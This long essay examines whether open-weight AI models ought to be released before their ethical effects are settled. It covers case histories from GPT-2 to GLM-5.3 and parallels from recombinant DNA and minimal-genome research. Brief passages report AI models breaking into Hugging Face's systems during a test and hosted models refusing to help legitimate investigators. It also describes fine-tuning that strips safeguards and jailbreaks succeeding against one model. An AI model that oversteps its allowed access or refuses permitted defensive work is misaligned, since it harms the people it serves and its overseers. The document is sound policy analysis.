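# The Fairness and Legitimacy of Releasing Open AI Models Before Their Ethical Implications Are Settled

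## What is the dispute over releasing open models before their ethics are settled?

The developer of an open-weight AI model lets anyone download its weights, the learned numbers that turn a user's input into the model's output. People who have the weights can run the model on their own machines, study it and alter it, and the developer cannot take the weights back. Some researchers and companies hold that a developer should finish examining a model's ethical effects before publishing it. Others reply that waiting also does harm and leaves a few firms in control of the technology. The argument has run from GPT-2, which the American company OpenAI released in 2019, to GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026.

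The stakes have risen as open models have become more capable. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, an international research agenda, advanced downloadable models are only several months behind the best closed ones.

### What a developer can still do after release

Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts. The result of that training is stored in the model's weights, which a developer can share to varying degrees. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts the options into six levels, from fully closed to fully open.

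With hosted access, the weights stay on the developer's servers and people use the model through a website or a programming interface. The developer keeps a good deal of control and can update the safety filters, revoke a customer's access, watch for patterns of abuse, or shut the system down (Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). This has drawbacks for users. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Release* that monitoring raises worries about surveillance and that a hosted model can change without notice. The developer's control is also incomplete, since some developers let customers retrain a hosted model, which can override its safeguards.

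Staged release spreads the decision to release a model over several steps, by model size, audience or time. How much control a developer keeps depends on what each step releases. A developer can end a trial in which vetted testers use a hosted model, but it cannot take back the published weights of a smaller version. Staging can also fail to hold back the weights. Solaiman recounts that in 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion in hosted form, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

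People often call any downloadable model "open source", though most developers publish the weights but not the training code or data. A fully open release includes all three. Publishing the weights already ends the developer's control over the model, so releasing the code and data gives up no further control, but it lets outsiders check what the model learned from.

| Kind of release | Monitor use | Patch every copy | Withdraw the model |
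|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Staged release | While the weights stay on its servers | While the weights stay on its servers | While the weights stay on its servers |
| Open weights | No | No, it can only offer a new version | No |
| Fully open (weights, code and data) | No | No, it can only offer a new version | No |

Downloading a model is easier than running it. Solaiman and colleagues calculated that Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, needs at least eight high-end processors, which cost about $200,000, not counting servers. Hardware is still a barrier for users who rent it instead or run the smaller versions that developers often publish for personal computers, but a lower one.

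### Why nobody can reverse an open release

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, deleting a model from a hosting platform such as Hugging Face is a significant barrier to many casual misusers, but motivated people can still get copies that others have stored or reposted. A developer can also publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. Developers can open a closed model at any time but can never close an open one, an asymmetry that *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai, treats as a defining feature of the subject.

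Some of an open model's safeguards are separate programs that screen requests and answers, and a person who runs the model at home can leave these out. Others are refusals that the developer trained into the weights, and further training, known as fine-tuning, can erase these with a small number of examples. Tse and colleagues cite experiments in which ten examples unrelated to a dangerous subject were enough to defeat methods meant to remove knowledge of it from a model. Once one skilled team has altered a model and posted it, other users need no skill to run it without the safeguards.

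A more durable defence is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so there is less to recover. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says this resists harmful fine-tuning ten times better than defences added after training, though the model may also lose useful abilities. A user can still supply the missing information in a prompt.

### The ethical questions a release raises

Paris, Moon and Guo (2025) argue in *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* that opening an AI model can require more ethical care than opening ordinary software. Their main example is misuse. People use generative models to commit fraud, spread disinformation and make sexual images of others without their consent. Many of these models' abilities are dual-use, meaning that they serve both good and bad ends. For example, a model that finds security flaws helps attackers as well as the people who want to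 repair the flaws.

Consent is a separate issue because it concerns what happened before the release. Developers train models on text and images that other people made, often without asking them. If someone objects, the developer of a hosted model can in principle retrain it or add a filter, but the developer of an open model can't change the copies others have already downloaded. Publishing the training data as well lets people discover that their work was used, but it also exposes that work to everyone else. People may also have objections that don't depend on consent. In *Automatic Authorities* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar imagines an image model trained only on pictures in the public domain, and asks whether artists whose living it undercuts could still justly object to its wide distribution.

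The dispute is also about power. Solaiman, who worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, when writing, sees the core tension as between opening models to share power and keeping them closed to limit harm. How much power a release shares is uncertain. Paris and colleagues point out that few organisations can afford to build a highly capable model, so those who download one still depend on somebody else to make the next.

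It remains unclear who is accountable when an outsider alters a published model and hurts someone with it. The blame might fall on the outsider, the developer, the platform that hosted the altered copy, or some combination of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves the question open.

A more speculative question is whether an AI model could have interests that matter morally. Philosophers disagree about this and about what would count as evidence. If a model did have such interests, publishing its weights would let people make any number of copies and treat them in ways nobody could supervise or stop.

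### Four meanings of "settled"

A demand to wait until the ethics are settled can mean waiting until someone has measured the risks, a review has finished, the people affected have had a hearing, or people agree on whether the release is morally right. These conditions would take very different amounts of time to meet.

A developer that has measured a model's risks must still judge whether they are acceptable. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tested how dangerous they could become if misused. Zhang reports that the larger model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on practical knowledge in biology that could aid misuse. The company also retrained the models for harmful purposes and found that they stayed below its threshold for high capability. But its study also concluded that the release could add some biological capability, and someone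 had to judge whether that was acceptable. Developers can also measure risks only as far as current tests allow. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that existing tests can reveal a dangerous system but "cannot show that it is safe."

A completed safety review may not end the argument over a release. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and published the weights on 28 August, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.ai, say the company published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. A month later, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) criticised the release for its weak safeguards. They wrote for Anthropic, which sells hosted access to competing models, so both sides have something to gain.

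It is harder to say when developers have finished hearing from the people a model affects. More than 1,000 researchers in over 30 working groups built the language model BLOOM in the open. That is a broader group than most models involve, but they were still researchers. Solaiman observes that the people most affected by AI systems rarely work at large technology companies, and argues that they should be able to shape the systems or refuse them. A developer could hold hearings and close them on a fixed date, but it is less clear whom to invite when anyone in the world can download the model.

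People may never agree on the ethics of open models. In a survey that Solaiman cites, researchers in natural language processing, the field that produced these models, split roughly in half over whether developers are ethically responsible for later misuse of a system they release. Cultures also disagree about what a model should produce, most plainly about sexual content, and no test result would settle that disagreement. The American political philosopher John Rawls considered this kind of disagreement normal in modern societies. He called it "reasonable pluralism", and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)* describes it as "effectively permanent".

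Requiring a developer to measure a model's risks or complete a review delays its release, but requiring the developer to wait for moral agreement comes close to a ban, whether or not the person proposing the rule wants one.

### Fairness and legitimacy

Complaints about the fairness of a release are easily confused with complaints about its legitimacy. Fairness concerns whether the benefits, risks and burdens fall on people in a way that someone could justify to each of them. Legitimacy concerns whether whoever made the decision had the right to make it and followed a procedure that others have reason to accept.

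Suppose an engineer copies a medical translation model from her employer's servers, against orders, and posts it online. Clinics that could not afford it start using it, nobody is harmed, and the company loses nothing because it had already dropped the product. The outcome may well be fair, but the engineer had no right to decide it. Now suppose that, after open hearings and a vote, a parliament orders a public laboratory to publish a voice-cloning model. The parliament had the right to decide this, but the result is unfair because fraudsters use the model mostly against elderly people, who get little use from it and no compensation.

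Philosophers disagree about whether an institution can be just without being legitimate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains that, for Rawls, a political institution can be legitimate but unjust, while a just one is always legitimate. The political philosopher Philip Pettit thinks an institution can also be just but illegitimate, because he ties justice to the social order a state imposes and legitimacy to how the state imposes it. The engineer's case fits Pettit's view more easily, though both men were writing about states.

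Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, extend the question to private firms. They study software that makes decisions about people, such as which job applicants to interview, and define power as the ability to make unilateral decisions that affect others' interests. Publishing a model's weights seems to fit that definition. They argue that legitimacy comes before fairness, because debating how fairly someone uses a power assumes they are entitled to have it. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that even power put to good use threatens people's equality and self-government if its holder lacks proper authority.

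A developer can answer that companies publish their own products every day under laws made by legitimate governments. Stone and Mittelstadt accept that powers of this kind need no second authorisation, but they argue that a new relation of power does need one. Reasonable people could differ on whether an irreversible release to the whole world creates such a relation or is just another product launch. A million downloads would show that many people want a model, but would not settle the question. Stone and Mittelstadt warn against treating public acceptance as proof of a right to decide, since the public thought well of Enron and Volkswagen until their misconduct came out.

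### The two positions

Advocates of caution argue that a release, unlike a delay, cannot be reversed, and that much of the risk falls on people who had no say in the decision. They conclude that a developer owes those people a finished ethical examination before it releases a model. Openness without that examination may not even serve the people it is meant for, since, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) puts it, "accessibility risks turning into exposure."

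Supporters of openness answer that withholding a model is also a decision, and one that also harms people. It lets a handful of companies choose who may use a powerful technology, for what and at what price, and it keeps out independent researchers who might find the model's faults. They also argue that moral agreement will not arrive, so insisting on it in effect favors the companies that already hold control. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, an essay in the Journal of Democracy, goes further and presents open models as the only thing that lets activists fight authoritarian governments.

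Both sides of the dispute have business interests. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia wants the United States to build more open models, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic favours more caution, according to an MIT Technology Review report summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026). Nvidia sells the hardware that open models run on, and Anthropic sells access to closed models. These interests are a reason to check both men's arguments, but not to dismiss them.

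Few people object to publishing weak models. For strong ones, Tse and colleagues suggest that the useful question is often which release channel to choose. Much of the remaining disagreement is about marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible.

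## In what order have AI developers done ethical review and open release?

In February 2019 OpenAI held back most of a new language model, GPT-2, because of what people might do with it. Across that case and five later releases, from BLOOM in 2022 to GLM-5.3 in 2026, the order of review and release varied. Some developers finished their checks before publishing the weights. In other cases the weights became public first, and outsiders worked out the consequences. The reviews ranged from writing a charter of values to a developer's attempt to make its own model as dangerous as it could.

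### GPT-2 (2019)

GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, which was new enough to alarm people. OpenAI built it in four sizes and published the smallest first: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. Parameters are the learned numbers that make up a model's weights. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain that OpenAI feared fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. Most of these researchers worked at OpenAI, so this is largely the company's own account.

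OpenAI expected the larger versions of GPT-2 to be more capable and so easier to misuse, and it learned from each release before making the next. Its staff watched forums with a history of spreading disinformation and consulted security experts and defence officials. Four outside institutions studied the larger models under a legal agreement or through a controlled interface. Cornell University studied how easily machine-written disinformation fools people, and a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still recognise GPT-2's writing after someone had retrained the model.

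OpenAI's staff and Cornell's researchers found little to justify holding the model back. On the forums they watched, OpenAI's staff saw people discussing misuse but no direct misuse, and those people showed little technical understanding. Cornell's researchers reported diminishing returns to size, with the larger versions only somewhat better at producing text that passed for human writing. OpenAI published the largest version in November.

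The evidence was weakest for the most dangerous groups, states and sophisticated criminals, which Solaiman and colleagues concede are hard to observe. They knew of several governments that had experimented with GPT-2. The partners had also not finished their work when OpenAI released the largest model. OpenAI also reasoned that a motivated group could rebuild that model anyway, because the company had already described GPT-2 and published smaller versions. This reason applied whether or not the model was safe. Students at Brown University had published a similar model, partly to show that outsiders could do it. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish another but changed his mind after discussing it with researchers.

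Critics had objected to the delay from the first week. Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning researcher at Caltech and Nvidia, accused OpenAI of hyping the danger and obstructing science, since other researchers could not reproduce its results without the model. The quiet nine months that followed did not settle the argument, because one would expect them both if GPT-2 had been harmless and if the delay had given people time to prepare.

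### BLOOM (2022)

The BigScience project began its ethical work before it trained BLOOM. Hugging Face coordinated the project, France supplied a public supercomputer, and participants set up groups on ethics, law and data alongside the groups that built the model. They wrote a charter of shared values, including inclusivity, openness and responsibility, to guide later decisions. Volunteers from several language communities helped choose the training text. About 62 per cent of it came from sources that participants picked and documented, and the rest came from a general crawl of the web.

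The charter had no legal force, so the project also wrote a licence, which it published in May 2022 while BLOOM was still training. The licence forbids 13 uses, including giving medical advice and predicting whether a person will commit a crime. Anyone who passes on the model or an altered version must pass on the restrictions too. The project released the weights under that licence in July.

This review came before the release and added almost no time, because it ran alongside the engineering. But it dealt mainly with values, data and permitted uses, and made no serious attempt to find out what someone determined to misuse the model could do with it. The licence is also hard to enforce, because someone has to discover the violation, which is difficult when the model runs on a private machine. Some open-source advocates disliked the licence because, under the usual definition, open-source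 software may not come with limits on what people use it for.

No major misuse of BLOOM is known, but this is weak evidence that the charter prevented misuse. With 176 billion parameters, the model was expensive to run, and it was weaker than the best closed models of the time.

### Stable Diffusion (2022)

A month after BLOOM, the British company Stability AI published Stable Diffusion, a model that makes images from written descriptions. The company had prepared somewhat by running a hosted trial for about two weeks, working with Hugging Face's legal and ethics staff, adapting BigScience's licence and adding a filter for sexual images. The filter was a separate program that users could switch off. The weights leaked before the trial ended, and Stability published them officially on 22 August 2022. Emad Mostaque, who then ran Stability, told The Verge that users were responsible for behaving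 ethically and legally.

Stability soon became more cautious, but it could not control the model's release alone. That autumn it held back version 1.5, citing concerns from regulators and the public. But in October the American company Runway, which had helped to develop the model, published version 1.5. Stability asked Hugging Face to take it down, then dropped the request. For version 2.0 in November, Stability filtered sexual images out of the training data. Many users complained about the results and stayed with 1.5.

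The best-documented harm is sexual imagery. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child abuse material online and has it removed, counted 20,254 AI-generated images posted to one dark web forum in a month. Its analysts assessed the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be illegal and judged 2,978 of them criminal under British law. In 2024 they found 3,512 more on the same forum. Dan Sexton, the charity's chief technology officer, said the charity believed offenders were making such images with open-source software that they downloaded, modified and ran on their own computers.

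Some of Stable Diffusion's problems came from its training data, which was drawn from LAION-5B, a public index of billions of images on the web. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 entries in the index that he suspected were child abuse material, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. A review before release could have caught this kind of problem, because it existed before anyone misused the model.

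Adults have been targets too. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted nearly 35,000 downloadable models that people had adapted to produce images of particular individuals. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times, and 96 per cent of the models depicted women. Many were variants of Stable Diffusion, and someone could make one with as few as 20 photographs of the victim.

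None of these counts measures how much abuse would have happened without the release. People faked sexual images before 2022, and hosted models have also produced them. In January 2026 users of Grok, a hosted model from Elon Musk's company xAI, made sexualised images of real women and children in large numbers. xAI could restrict the feature after the outcry, but Stability could do nothing about the copies of version 1.5.

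### LLaMA (2023)

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. Its main precaution was to try to limit access to researchers, offering the weights for non-commercial use to those whose applications it approved. Touvron and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, had also run the models through standard tests for toxic, biased and false statements.

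Meta's restriction of LLaMA to approved applicants lasted about a week. Someone posted the weights on the message board 4chan in early March, and copies spread. Meta asked some sites to remove them but kept approving applications, and said its approach still balanced responsibility with openness. That same month, researchers at Stanford University turned the smallest LLaMA model into a passable chatbot for less than $600. They soon closed their public demonstration, partly because of the chatbot's output, but they had already made their method public.

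In June two American senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta to ask what risk assessment it had done before the release. Meta had chosen who could use that model, but the next month it published Llama 2 for nearly anyone to download and use commercially. It had also tested Llama 2 more thoroughly, with more than 350 people trying to provoke harmful answers. It is hard to say how much the leak influenced these changes.

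### gpt-oss (2025)

Gpt-oss was OpenAI's first language model release with published weights since GPT-2. On 11 July 2025, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release, due the following week, to allow more safety tests, because "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back." OpenAI published two models on 5 August, about three weeks late.

With GPT-2, OpenAI had waited to see what people did with a weaker version. Before releasing gpt-oss, its researchers tested how dangerous a misuser could make the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues (2025) retrained gpt-oss to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking. They compared the result with OpenAI's closed model o3, which outperformed it, and with open models that anyone could already download, such as those from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba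 and Moonshot AI. In biology, the retrained gpt-oss scored slightly higher than the other open models on some tests but did not advance the frontier much. Outside experts commented on the method and OpenAI adopted some of their suggestions, but the company made the release decision itself.

The case for release therefore rested on marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond that of models already openly available. This comparison is sensible, but each open release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a series of developers could each add a little risk and together add a great deal. The worst-case tests also covered only two kinds of danger and did not address, for example, consent or who gains power from a release.

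Even so, gpt-oss could have failed this review in a way that was not possible in the earlier ones, because OpenAI had defined high capability in advance and the tests could have shown that the model reached it. Within days of the release, users began posting versions with the refusals removed. OpenAI's researchers had assumed this would happen, so their risk estimate did not rely on the refusals.

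### GLM-5.3 (2026)

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, a further-trained version of GLM-5.2, in hosted form on 14 August 2026. Z.ai wrote in the model card that "cyber capability developed faster than we expected," though Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* that Z.ai had specifically trained the model to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the surprise was how much better the model became at writing attacks that exploit flaws. Its score on CyberGym, which tests finding known flaws, rose from 77.2 to 84.5 per cent, while its score on ExploitBench, which tests writing attacks, more than doubled from 24.4 to 54.4 per cent.

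Z.ai acknowledged "clear dual-use risks" in an announcement quoted by the website traeai, and promised a staged release. It would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, and selected security partners would evaluate the model in controlled settings. A Concordia AI researcher said that, to the best of their knowledge, this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying an open release (*China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence*, 2026). Concordia is not an independent observer, because it produced the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse and colleagues) jointly with Z.ai.

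*Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and several Chinese security firms had already taken part in trials of the model's skills, which uncovered 2,436 verified flaws in 269 software projects. Such trials help to show how dangerous a model could be. Deciding whether to release it is a separate task, and Z.ai had named a release date before the two weeks of evaluation began.

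It is also unclear how much the delay could improve the safeguards. *Anthropic Report Names Zhipu's GLM-5.3* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper Securities Times, describes three layers: Z.ai screened requests as they reached its service, checked the purpose of a task while the model worked on it, and trained the model to refuse dangerous demands. Z.ai said at the launch that only the refusal training would still work once the weights were public. Strengthening the other two layers could therefore protect only the hosted service, not downloaded copies. KIberblick concludes that outsiders cannot judge what the delay achieved.

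Z.ai had reason to expect trouble with that remaining layer. In July, a month after GLM-5.2's release, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) had published an assessment which found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop attacks. On 17 August, Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, which sells closed models, linked to the GLM-5.3 launch and warned that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape."

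There was some evidence that the alarm was overdone, but it concerned only Kimi K3, another leading Chinese open model. In July, American and British government testers had tried Kimi K3 on the 41 tasks of ExploitBench. It never achieved the most severe result, running arbitrary code on the target, while the best closed models with their safeguards off did so on 20 tasks on average. By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent on the same benchmark, against 32.2 per cent for Kimi K3.

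The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August, exactly two weeks after the launch. By 6 September the site's counter showed 410,074 downloads over the previous month. One user can download a model many times, so the number of people was probably lower, but the figure gives an idea of how quickly copies spread beyond the developer's control.

The licence lets people use, alter, share and sell the model, with one unusual exception. A company that offers AI models as a service and takes in more than $10 billion over 12 months, including affiliates, must pass a security review by Z.ai before any commercial use. Z.ai decides what the review covers. The clause applies to a few giant cloud companies, which are among the easiest users to hold to account, and the licence has no comparable requirement for an individual who downloads the model to break into a hospital's network. A smaller version,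 GLM-5.3-Flash, was released a day earlier under a standard licence without this clause.

KIberblick argues that the release lowers the barrier for attackers less than headlines suggest. Even the most heavily compressed version takes up 217 gigabytes, and anyone who can afford the hardware to run it could have paid $20 for access to a hosted model instead. This is a fair point about cost, but KIberblick also notes that an attacker on a hosted service risks being blocked, while no provider can block someone who runs the model on their own machine.

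Z.ai presented the release as a service to cybersecurity defenders. According to Eduardo Baptista and Laurie Chen of Reuters, it argued that advanced tools should also be available to open-source developers and small security teams, rather than being left to a few closed-model companies. This argument was aimed at Anthropic, which had given its Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for flaws.

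Z.ai had a good example of how open weights help defenders. Earlier in the summer, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test that went wrong. When Hugging Face investigated, the leading American models refused to help because of their safeguards, so it used Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Safeguards that cannot distinguish investigators from intruders hinder defenders, who can avoid the problem by using open-weight models. By mid-September, Z.ai said, 100 security companies had built its GLM models into their products or work.

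CAISI published its findings on GLM-5.3 on 17 September, 20 days after the weights came out. It called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity so far and put it about four months behind the leading American systems, according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

Anthropic followed on 29 September. Fasano and colleagues had GLM-5.3 attempt complete attacks on software in a test environment. It succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, while Claude Mythos Preview had succeeded in 56. They also reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards on. They judged that the release significantly increased what malicious actors could do, but acknowledged that it could also help defenders.

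Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and the findings make its own policy of restricted access look good. But CAISI's estimate supports the findings on capability, since Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, about four months before GLM-5.3. The comparison of safeguards is harder to interpret because Anthropic can put filters around Claude that no downloadable model can keep. Better refusals in GLM-5.3 would have stopped some casual misusers, but much of Anthropic's complaint applies to any release of such a model's weights.

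Two more assessments came at the end of October. Irregular, a security firm that has also tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic, ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open model, and refused none of the offensive tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its evaluation on 30 October, and Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 had more than twice its predecessor's ability to develop attack code.

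Z.ai did not immediately answer Reuters' request for comment on Irregular's findings. In an article about Anthropic's report, the Securities Times answered the charge of lax safeguards by pointing to Z.ai's three layers of protection, but two of those layers stay on Z.ai's servers when someone downloads the model. The testers' results do not show how many people have used GLM-5.3 in real attacks, which is much harder to find out than what the model can do in a laboratory.

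### Who reviewed the models, and whether a review stopped anything

| Model | Who reviewed it before open release | Wait for the weights | How the weights came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI and four research partners | Nine months for the largest version | OpenAI published them in steps |
| BLOOM | The project's own working groups | Almost none, as review ran alongside training | The project published them with limits on use |
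| Stable Diffusion | Stability AI, with Hugging Face staff | About two weeks | They leaked, then Stability published them |
| LLaMA | Meta | None for approved researchers | They leaked after about a week |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI, with comments from outside experts | About three weeks beyond the planned date | OpenAI published them |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai and selected security partners | Two weeks | Z.ai published them on schedule |

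No review permanently stopped a release in any of the six cases, and no outside reviewer had the power to stop one. Developers chose the partners, set the questions and made the decision. The reviews did affect the timing of GPT-2's release and the terms on which people received BLOOM. Only OpenAI, with gpt-oss, had stated a level of danger that would count as failing its tests.

Six published models are also a biased sample, because a model that fails its review is never openly released. In one small case, discussion led Leahy not to publish his copy of GPT-2. Hugging Face also decided in 2019 not to release some of its internal language models. There may be many more such cases that nobody outside the companies has heard of.

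The waits shortened as the models became more capable. OpenAI took nine months to release a model that wrote plausible paragraphs, while Z.ai took two weeks to release one that could carry out parts of a cyberattack. Better testing explains some of this, because a laboratory can now try to provoke a model's worst behaviour directly instead of watching forums for months. Competition probably explains some of it too, since several rivals may release stronger models while a developer waits nine months today.

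Almost all the reviewers were technical specialists. BigScience came closest to hearing from the people its model would affect, by involving language communities in choosing the data. The women and children whose faces appeared in sexual images made with Stable Diffusion had no comparable part in the decision to release it.

The most independent review of GLM-5.3 came from CAISI, which published its verdict 20 days after the weights were released, too late to affect the decision to release them. For GLM-5.2, it finished its assessment 22 days after release. Z.ai might have had the GLM-5.3 verdict before releasing the weights if it had given CAISI access at the launch and waited about a week longer, although a Chinese company may have its own reasons not to let the American government examine a model first.

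## What happened when other sciences stopped to settle the ethics first?

Biologists and climate scientists have sometimes accepted a halt to their work. Geneticists suspended a class of experiments in 1974, influenza researchers did the same in 2012, and scientists at Harvard University gave up an outdoor test of solar geoengineering after years of objections. Other scientists sought ethical advice or public agreement before going further with building a minimal genome or editing human embryos. These efforts produced workable safety rules more than once, but they did much less to resolve disagreements about whether the work was right.

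### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, objected that the altered bacteria might spread among people, and Berg dropped that part of the plan. Two years later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer made it far easier to produce recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms. Other scientists began ringing Berg to ask for the materials. According to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), a history of the episode, Berg asked the callers about the dangers and found that they had not considered them.

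In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which asked colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They wanted the halt to last until someone had evaluated the hazards or found a way to contain them, and they called for an international meeting early in 1975. They admitted they were acting on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk".

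Many scientists were dismayed, but *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) reports that everyone complied. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, with a few lawyers and 16 journalists. The scientists argued for days about risks that nobody could measure. On the last evening the lawyers warned them they could be personally liable for an accident, and by morning the organisers had a proposal.

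*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended that most recombinant DNA research resume, with containment matched to the estimated risk. The safest experiments needed only ordinary precautions, such as lab coats and a ban on eating. The riskiest needed airlocks, showers and bacteria that could not grow outside the laboratory. A few experiments stayed off limits, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. The halt had lasted about seven months for most work.

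The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued formal guidelines for recombinant DNA research in the summer of 1976. It could enforce them because it funded the vast majority of the projects and could withhold its money, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Companies did not have to follow the guidelines but did so anyway, according to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015). When no harm appeared, the NIH loosened the rules in 1978 and 1980 and made them voluntary in 1981.

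By 1976 the argument had spread well beyond the scientists. Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA work that year, and Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called a public hearing. One protester brought a sign with the words "No recombination without representation!", according to Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI*. The city council imposed a three-month moratorium in July, later extended it by three months, and set up a review board of residents that included a nun, an engineer and a community activist. The board heard 75 hours of testimony and deliberated for 25, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. In January 1977 it decided unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's, and the council soon wrote almost all of the board's recommendations into law.

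The people of Cambridge were not represented at Asilomar, and no one from the developing world took part. The organisers had also kept ethics and biological weapons off the agenda. *CRISPR Democracy*, an essay by Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that the scientists narrowed the question to the risks they knew best and then expected everyone else to defer to their answer. Those scientists also stood to gain the most from permissive rules. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that they "were making public policy. And they were making it in private."

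Benjamin Hurlbut returned to the subject on the conference's fiftieth anniversary in *Taking responsibility* (2025), where he grants that self-regulation may have secured scientists' autonomy in the short run but argues that it eventually bred distrust. *CRISPR Democracy* uses the long fight over genetically modified crops as its main example, because Asilomar's participants never discussed deliberately releasing altered organisms. The argument is plausible, though a broader meeting in 1975 might not have prevented a quarrel over products that did not yet exist.

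Berg and Singer reply that leaving ethics out was deliberate, because time was short and the applications that worried people were still speculative. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, adds that the public trusted the scientists because they had raised the alarm, against their own interests, and had let journalists watch them argue. His best evidence is that hundreds of millions of experiments have caused no documented harm to public health.

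That record is not evidence that the precautions worked, because the dangers turned out to be close to non-existent. Grace points out that the weakened bacteria were hardier than their makers believed. She also imagines a dangerous organism that would escape about once a month, and precautions that halve the chance of escape. The precautions would halve the harm if the organism caused stomach aches, but if it destroyed civilisation, they would only delay the destruction by about a month.

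Many scientists feared that public debate would cripple the research, but the residents on the Cambridge board took about six months to reach nearly the same rules as the NIH. They too had ruled on safety, though. Ethan Signer, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said on television in 1977 that the real issue was "whether we should do this stuff in the first place". Neither Asilomar nor the board had tried to settle that question.

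### The minimal genome

In the late 1990s the American geneticist Craig Venter sought a review from bioethicists before trying to build a genome that contained only the genes an organism needs. His institute was studying *Mycoplasma genitalium*, which has the fewest genes of any organism known to grow independently in the laboratory (Gibson, 2010). The team was disrupting its genes to find out which ones it needed.

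In *Ethical Considerations in Synthesizing a Minimal Genome*, Cho, Magnus and colleagues (1999) found nothing in the project that crossed a fundamental moral line, but they raised concerns about biological weapons, escapes into the environment and patents. They also worried that people might value life less if they came to see it as only a set of genes. *Playing God, Carefully*, a reply on a website about philosophical naturalism, attributes this worry to a "fear of mechanism", and no experiment could have settled the disagreement.

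Venter's team announced in 2002 that it was going ahead, with money from the US Department of Energy. It is hard to say how much of the three-year gap was due to ethical concerns, since Venter had spent much of it competing with the public Human Genome Project. The reviewers had no power to stop the work, and the wider public had no chance to be heard.

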